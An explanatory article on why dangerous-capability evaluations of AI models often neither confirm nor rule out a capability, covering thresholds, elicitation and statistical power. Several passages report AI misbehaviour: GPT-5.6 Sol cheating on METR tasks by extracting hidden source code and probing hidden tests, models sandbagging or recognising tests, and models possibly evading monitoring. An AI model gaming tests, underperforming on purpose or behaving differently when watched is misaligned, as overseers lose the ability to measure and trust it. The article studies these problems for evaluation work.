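# Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities That Tests Neither Confirm Nor Rule Out

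## What does it mean that a dangerous capability is neither confirmed nor ruled out?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and outside evaluators, including government institutes, run their own. Some tests are sets of exam questions. In others, the model works through a long task with software tools, or experts spend days trying to get dangerous help from it, a practice called red-teaming. The most expensive tests recruit volunteers to attempt a task with and without the model to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with its help. Developers publish the results in a model report, which most of them call a system card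 or model card.

Many of these tests neither show that the model has the capability nor exclude it. This is still common with the newest models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 commentary on the safety documents for Google's latest model, thezvi noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the company's own thresholds.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. Developers derive these thresholds from a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what route, and what the AI would add. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance,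 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Evaluations then have to establish whether a model has reached the threshold. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they can do so only with sufficient elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a task that stands in for the harmful one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): if experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, evaluators can test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures.

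### From a worry to a hypothesis

A test cannot settle the claim that "the model may help with biology," because almost any result is compatible with it. Even explaining photosynthesis counts as helping with biology. A testable claim has to specify which version of the model, with which tools and safeguards, helps whom with what task, compared with what, and by how much. A hypothetical Model A can illustrate these details one at a time.

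The version matters because developers test several snapshots of a model during training, and the snapshots differ. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported a trial in which volunteers planned the acquisition of a bioweapon with help from an early snapshot of its model Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said this snapshot was probably less capable than the final model. So the claim should be about the build of Model A that went on sale on 1 March, not about "Model A" in general.

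The Frontier Model Forum points out that tools can change a test's result, since a model that fails today may pass once someone connects it to software that does not yet exist. Safeguards also affect what the test measures. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separates what a model knows, how well it resists misuse, and how harmful its answers are when it gives them. A model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them. Another may refuse nearly everything and still give usable instructions on the few requests it answers. To measure the underlying ability, evaluators therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that produce refusals. Suppose Model A has web search switched on and its refusals removed.

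The next thing to specify is the actor. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes every actor as having some of the necessary expertise, money, materials and access before using any AI. The same advice can therefore fill a gap for a novice but add nothing for a trained virologist. The Model A example assumes that the actors are science graduates who have never worked in a laboratory.

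The task for Model A is to grow a clean culture of baker's yeast in a teaching laboratory within four weeks. Writing a correct procedure is a different task, which a model might help with a great deal even if it helped very little with growing the yeast.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 tests used those available in 2023, so the same performance could count as more uplift at one company than at the other. The test of Model A will compare its users with similar graduates who have only internet search.

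What remains is the level of concern, the size of effect that would matter. For its planning trial Anthropic put numbers on this: it judged that a fivefold improvement would create significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable. For Model A, suppose that the worrying effect is a doubling. The vague worry has now become this:

> With web search on and refusals removed, the build of Model A released on 1 March at least doubles the share of science graduates without laboratory experience who can grow a clean yeast culture in a teaching laboratory within four weeks, compared with similar graduates who have only internet search.

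A trial can contradict this hypothesis. If 20% of graduates succeed with internet search, the hypothesis predicts that at least 40% will succeed with Model A. Changing any part of it, such as restoring the model's refusals, produces a different hypothesis, which may have a different answer. The wording also makes clear that the trial would not test whether success with yeast tells us much about success with a dangerous organism. That link needs its own argument, written down next to the hypothesis.

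A specific claim that a model has a dangerous capability is an unresolved hypothesis if current evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out. It stays open until someone retires it, which means closing it with a stated reason and conditions for reopening it.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

Evaluators can decide before a test what its scores will mean. They take the capability as present if the score is above a rule-in threshold, and as absent if it is below a rule-out threshold. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, models had to complete long, multi-step virology tasks. The rule-out threshold was 50% and the rule-in threshold was 80%, and for a score between them Anthropic would need further evaluation.

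Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one of these tasks and 63.5% on the other. Anthropic's comment was that the model remained below the rule-in threshold. This is correct, but the scores were also above the rule-out threshold, so the virology tasks on their own left the matter open. (Anthropic's overall conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern leaned on its other tests too.)

The gap between the thresholds exists because they rest on different assumptions. Ruling a capability out assumes that a model with it would pass the test, while ruling it in assumes that a model that passes has it. It is hard to build one test for which both assumptions hold, and many tests support only the first. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes a made-up example of a multiple-choice exam on laboratory troubleshooting, on which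 science undergraduates score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone in a lab, so a model that scores under 60% very likely cannot give that help. A score over 60% shows only that the model can answer the questions, and the example treats it as minor evidence that calls for more testing.

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence against a dangerous capability than passing is for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with the capability would pass 95% of the time and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that the model has the capability should drop to about 11% if it fails, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11. If it passes, the evaluator should rise only to about 61%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

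This depends heavily on the 95% figure. If clumsy prompting makes capable models fail 40% of the time, they fail as often as incapable ones, and a fail leaves the probability that the model is capable at 50%. The same happens if capable models refuse or deliberately underperform, so a rule-out threshold is only as reliable as the elicitation used in the test.

The essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this property of the tests a "weird one-directionality" and says that companies respond to each pass by making the next test harder. Anthropic's 2025 results include several tests that were no longer useful. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten human experts, who average 22.1%, on a set of virology questions. On a programming task, Anthropic would have counted a success rate below 20% as ruling out a certain level of software skill. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts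 (28%), and Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid way to rule anything out.

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, that does not confirm that the model has it. Anthropic described most of its evaluations as rule-out tests, and wrote that rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants. A developer can therefore lose its evidence of safety well before it has any evidence of danger. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

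Anthropic has since partly moved away from this scheme. Its February 2026 policy puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But the people making that assessment still have to combine the results of individual tests, so they need to know whether each test can provide evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, evidence that it doesn't, or both.

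### Five states behind one phrase

"We could not rule it out" can describe at least five situations, and they call for different work.

Sometimes a capability is neither confirmed nor ruled out because nobody has run the test. Anthropic disclosed in its 2025 system card that it ran no specific evaluations of its own for chemical weapons and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. It is hard for outsiders to tell when a test has not been run. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight developers had published about their tests and entered "Not Mentioned" for five of them under automated AI research, but some of the five may have run tests without disclosing them.

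Or somebody has run it with too little data. Anthropic's planning trial had groups of 8 to 10 people. Those with internet access alone scored 25% ± 13% on average, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times. If the plus-or-minus figures are margins of error on the averages, the true ratio could lie anywhere from a little under 1 to above 4, and Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8. More participants would narrow that range. They are not always a practical remedy, though: when the behaviour in question is rare enough, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues, no affordable number of trials makes a null result informative. (A null result is a test that finds no success, or no statistically significant effect.)

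Results can also conflict. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder answer format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare these results and suggest that scores may have reached a ceiling in the easier format, hiding the difference between the models. This explanation came from asking why the two sets of results disagreed, and running either version again with more questions of the same kind would not have revealed it.

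Many apparent conflicts disappear when the hypotheses are stated in full. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multi-stage procedure. These results can both be right, because the first study tested whether people could write a protocol and the second tested whether they could carry out a procedure in the lab.

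The protocol study better illustrates a different problem, in which the result is clear but the task may be a poor proxy for the real-world capability. The effect on writing is large, but repeating the study with ten times as many people would not show how far a good written protocol gets a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic had the same reservation about its planning trial, and called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios. Resolving this doubt requires a more realistic task, or separate evidence that links performance on the written task to performance on the real one.

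Lastly, the measurement may be fine but the threshold vague. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions on which it expected human experts to score around 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%. Anthropic could not say what this implied, because it had no way to decide what a passing score would be. It also wrote that there was no "bright line" at which its threat models for AI systems that do research autonomously become concerning. Further testing cannot fix this, because the published thresholds use many words like "significantly" and "meaningful", and someone has to decide what those words mean. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds when they design a test, and not debate them while it is running. If evaluators choose a definition after seeing the scores, they will know which one gives the convenient answer, and that could influence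 their choice.

A hypothesis can be in more than one of these states at once. Anthropic's planning trial, for example, had both small groups and a weak proxy, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

All five describe evidence status, which is what the data show about a hypothesis. Action status is what the developer does about it, and a developer can act before the evidence is settled. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*) while the capability remained unresolved. The presence or absence of strong safeguards therefore does not prove whether a developer found the danger or ruled it out.

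## Why do evaluations so often fail to settle the question?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework in which it had promised stronger safeguards for models that reached certain capability thresholds. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

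Its example was biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models have enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that a given model poses low risk. But passing these tests is not a strong argument for high risk either. Anthropic also supported a slower, more realistic study, a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

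Despite this delay, a study can still be useful if it confirms a danger, but it is much less useful if it finds none. If volunteers got a lot of help from last year's model, they would probably get at least as much from its stronger successor. But if they got little help, the successor may have the skill that last year's model lacked.

Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty left it with what it called "a weak external case". Anthropic gave this account while loosening its policy, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes as a plan and not a set of commitments. That is a reason to compare its account with the experience of other developers and outside evaluators, who have the same difficulty for several separate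 reasons.

### The test task is not the harmful task

The less a test resembles the harmful task it stands in for, the less informative its result is. Some biology tests, for example, plant errors in published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that success on these tests is not direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The test puts the mistake in the text the model reads, whereas in a laboratory the protocol may be fine and the trouble may come from a contaminated bottle. The model can use that kind of detail only if the user notices it and mentions it.

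Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos, to use Batalis's example, may still pick Vientiane from a list where the other options are London, Paris and Rome. Developers rely heavily on questions with fixed answers that a computer can grade. In the model reports Ho and Berg examined, such questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are popular for good reason, since they are the only tests whose scores outsiders can easily compare between companies and over time.

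Even a precise test score doesn't establish how well a model would handle a real attacker's problems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. Evaluators can predict that it will do about as well on further questions from that set, but an attacker's problems don't come from the set. They may be harder, or they may be easier if the attacker can try approaches that the test did not allow for.

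How scores translate into harm is also uncertain. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the benchmarks it covers reduce safety to pass/fail rates, and warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Similarly, a model that doubles its predecessor's virology score need not double the number of people who could misuse it. More realistic tests have their own difficulties. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

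### Weak elicitation looks the same as inability

Better elicitation can greatly change a score. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that provides tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

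The number of attempts alone can greatly change a model's test score. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%.

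Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes its reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much trouble. Even this generous rule misses some capable models, because a model with a 10% success rate fails all ten tries about 35% of the time.

How many attempts an evaluator should allow depends on the threat model. Someone attacking a computer system can often run the model a hundred times and see which attempt worked. A novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right, and would need weeks to try them all. A score over many attempts is therefore a good guide to the risk of cyberattacks but may overstate the risk from the novice in the laboratory.

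Outsiders can rarely judge any of this because developers mostly keep the details of their elicitation private. But poor elicitation isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that one Meta model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled them out.

### Nobody has said which score would count

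Some thresholds are still too vague for any test to show whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model to work on difficult scientific problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

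Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with this decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair because the estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. Judged by feasibility, the model is well short of the threshold, but judging it by time saved requires knowing whether saving 30 days, or 60, would be enough to reach it.

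*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. It describes the tests as good but objects that DeepMind did not say what score would imply safety.

A loosely worded threshold also makes disagreements hard to resolve. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomy either. thezvi objects, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times. When an estimate is this uncertain, people who agree on the data can still disagree about whether the threshold has been reached, and vague wording makes this more likely.

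### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations also depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to test them. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

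The resulting error can be in either direction. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although it had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. Such comparisons are less helpful for a capability threshold, where evaluators need to know how capable a model is, not just whether it is more capable than another.

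OpenAI was studying how models behave, not the limits of what they can do. For dangerous capabilities, the main concern is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which says that a model could sandbag on a person's instructions or by its own choice, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. These possibilities make low scores harder to interpret, though they do not show that any particular low score results from sandbagging.

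### One dataset, three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the main uncertainty came from scoring. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

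GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on the decision:

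| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

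Each treatment depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the attempts as failures is right if the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes is right if it could have. Discarding them works if the model cheats about as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

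METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and the highest was well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks to be reliable. Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much, because it would mostly have produced more cheating to classify. METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on, or some other evidence of what it could do without cheating. If the threat is hacking, finding hidden source code is also a skill that an attacker would value, so the same attempt could reasonably count as a failure in a test of software engineering and a success in a test of breaking into systems.

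Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The judgment seems reasonable, but the time-horizon measurement did little to support it, and an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from it.

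OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR adds that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether future models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

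### What better test design can fix

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests. Unlike most of the tests above, safety evaluations as Anthropic defines them measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities", so refusals can count in a model's favour. Much of the advice still applies to dangerous-capability evaluations.

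Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists the three steps Anthropic prioritizes: define what the test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human judgment, and report uncertainty. Defining the measure first would answer thezvi's question about Mythos 5.2 if the developer also said what score would count. It would not have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR had a standard rule for cheating and reported its uncertainty in full, yet the result was still inconclusive. These practices did let readers see how inconclusive it was.

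Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's answers, so it is important to check the graders. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such graders may overlook harmful information or favour longer responses. They may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful instructions. In a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, the AI model it tested agreed with experienced researchers about the quality of safety research proposals in only 60% of cases. A grader with similar weaknesses could also distort a capability test, for example by giving high marks to a long laboratory protocol that would not work.

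Anthropic also recommends new and varied questions, since old ones may be in a model's training data. It advises using conversations with several turns too, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Its advice on running tests safely may make it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. After its own incidents, the company temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This is a sensible precaution, but a test without internet access may understate what a model could do for a user who has it.

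### Do tests only ever give lower bounds?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything it can do. Someone may later find better scaffolding or train the model further, and a model that has most of the skills for a task might even pick up the missing ones from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart say that more thorough testing cannot overcome this limit as long as evaluators measure abilities by observing behaviour.

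A pass sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model solved the task by the means that the test was supposed to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, obtained correct answers to tasks that it may not have been able to solve. Even a valid pass sets a bound only for the test task, not for the real task it stands in for.

The case against upper bounds depends on what they are meant to limit. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no list of failed attempts can prove that no method will ever get a model to do something. But threat models usually involve a narrower claim about what particular people can get a model to do with the means they have. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle support such a claim about misuse, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

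Suppose evaluators want to know whether Model A could help science graduates without laboratory experience grow yeast. They remove its refusals, train it further on laboratory troubleshooting, give it search tools, and have specialists improve the prompts for a month. If it still does badly on questions much easier than the real task, a graduate with an ordinary subscription and four weeks is unlikely to get better results from it. The failure supports an upper bound on what this build can do for these users.

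Several things could undermine this conclusion. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, attackers can retrain the model too, and the evaluators lose most of their advantage. A government with its own specialists might outdo the evaluators even without the weights. Sandbagging could also undermine the conclusion. Further training may counter sandbagging where humans can supply good examples, but Barnett and Thiergart note that people can't supply examples of attacks no one has thought of.

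A very low score doesn't rule out a dangerous capability either. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% would have looked far below any plausible danger level, but better scaffolding raised it to 71%. The safety margin should therefore be larger than the gains others have achieved by improving elicitation on similar tasks. The bound also needs a date, because public tools improve and a graduate next year may have better scaffolding than evaluators have now.

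None of this makes upper bounds reliable for a model that might act on its own against its developer's wishes. The relevant limit is then the model's own abilities, and it might use some that the evaluators never managed to elicit.

Developers don't always need such thorough elicitation. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that easy tests or weak elicitation are fine for a model well short of danger, as long as the developer is running the full evaluation by the time a model crosses the threshold. This works only while models fail the easy tests. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of them, so setting an upper bound on their capabilities would require harder tests, including slow and expensive trials with people.

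## How much can a null or weak result rule out?

When a model fails a test, evaluators can still estimate how high its success rate might be. Suppose they ask the hypothetical Model A to break into a practice computer network 20 times, starting afresh each time, and it never gets in. Its true success rate could be zero, but it could also be 5%, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 20 runs about 36% of the time.

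### From zero successes to an upper bound

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. After 59 runs it is just under 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so a bound ten times lower needs about ten times as many runs. Anthropic's old pass rule would have required only ten failures, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

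The 95% means that if Model A's true success rate were above 14%, evaluators would see 20 straight failures less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 14%, which would also depend on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

An upper bound of 5% on the per-run success rate may be reassuring about an attacker with a single attempt, but at a 5% rate, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is 99.4%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a per-run rate below about 0.05%, and showing that the rate is this low takes over 5,800 runs without a success.

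### Harmless models often fail to clear the test

Suppose evaluators consider a success rate of 5% or more dangerous, and will declare the capability absent if Model A fails all 59 runs. A model with a success rate that high has less than a 5% chance of failing every run, so the evaluators will rarely clear a dangerous model.

The test also often fails to clear harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 1% is well below the danger level, but it has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs. After exactly one success, the upper bound is 7.8%, so the evaluators can't exclude a rate of 5%, but they haven't shown that the model is dangerous either.

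The chance that a test reaches a conclusion when that conclusion is true is called its power. Evaluators can increase it by planning more runs and tolerating a few successes. Each design in this table wrongly clears a model with a 5% success rate no more than 5% of the time:

| Planned runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
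| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

Evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 59 runs, see a success, and then try another 59 hoping to see none, a model with a 5% success rate gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of being cleared roughly doubles, to 9.5%.

### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, proposes a one-sided test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and reject this assumption only if the data are strong enough, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The paper is listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but the page gives only an abstract and doesn't say whether the paper belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

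They also derive a version that lets evaluators stop early without raising the error rate. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose evaluators want to know whether Model A's success rate is 5%, the dangerous rate, or 1%. After each run, they update the ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 5% to how likely they would be at 1%. A success is five times as likely at 5%, so it multiplies the ratio by five. A failure is slightly more likely at 1%, so it divides the ratio by about 1.04. The evaluators stop when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which keeps the chance of mistaking either rate for the other at around 5%.

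This test ends after 72 runs if the model fails every one, and each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. By Wald's standard approximation, the test takes 107 runs on average for a model with a true success rate of 1%, about 40% fewer than the 181 needed by the fixed design with similar error rates. That agrees with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. An individual test can still run longer than the fixed design if the early results are mixed.

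Testing several capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out the capability it measures. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each test would have to meet a 0.5% standard. If the threshold is a 5% success rate, ruling out a capability after no successes would then take 104 runs instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a Simes correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a looser standard at each step down the list.

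A developer that separately reports that each of ten capabilities is absent needs to correct for multiple tests if it wants to be confident that none of those reports is wrong. But if it will declare the model safe only when the model passes all ten tests, the ordinary 5% standard is enough, because a model with even one of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

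According to their abstract, several widely cited evaluations that reported negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is plausible given how many runs even a 5% threshold requires, but the abstract doesn't name the evaluations, so readers can't tell from it which published reassurances to trust less.

### The GPT-4 study and its correction

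Most trials with people assume that the model makes no difference and reject that assumption only if the data are strong enough, which puts the burden of proof on showing danger. With too little data, the reassuring assumption stands, and a strict statistical correction makes it harder to report danger rather than safety.

This was disputed in early 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The experts got a version that didn't refuse risky questions, while the students got the ordinary one. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved the model.

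With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found no statistically significant difference. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each would have needed a p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect) below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

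Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should not have used the correction. He said it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear idea of what they are looking for, whereas this study had one obvious question, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that each condition had only 25 people. Walsh (2024) describes the use of the correction as the core objection in the public criticism of the study.

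Marcus seems right on the main question. If the threat model is that GPT-4 makes people more accurate overall, total accuracy is the natural thing to test, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the increase would then have been statistically significant. But a significant increase isn't necessarily large enough to matter. OpenAI said it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous, and its study measured access to information, not laboratory work.

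Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the concerning score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, five successes would still split at least this favourably to it about 17% of the time. He also picked this result from ten combinations of task and group, which is the kind of selection the correction is meant to account for. Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants in one group could raise its scores on every task.

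OpenAI wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, but that in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. It also said that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of hands-on work came two years later. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. CSIS contrasted this trial's laboratory result with the study of written protocols.

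The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

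The main endpoint was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On its own, this result is compatible with AI models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

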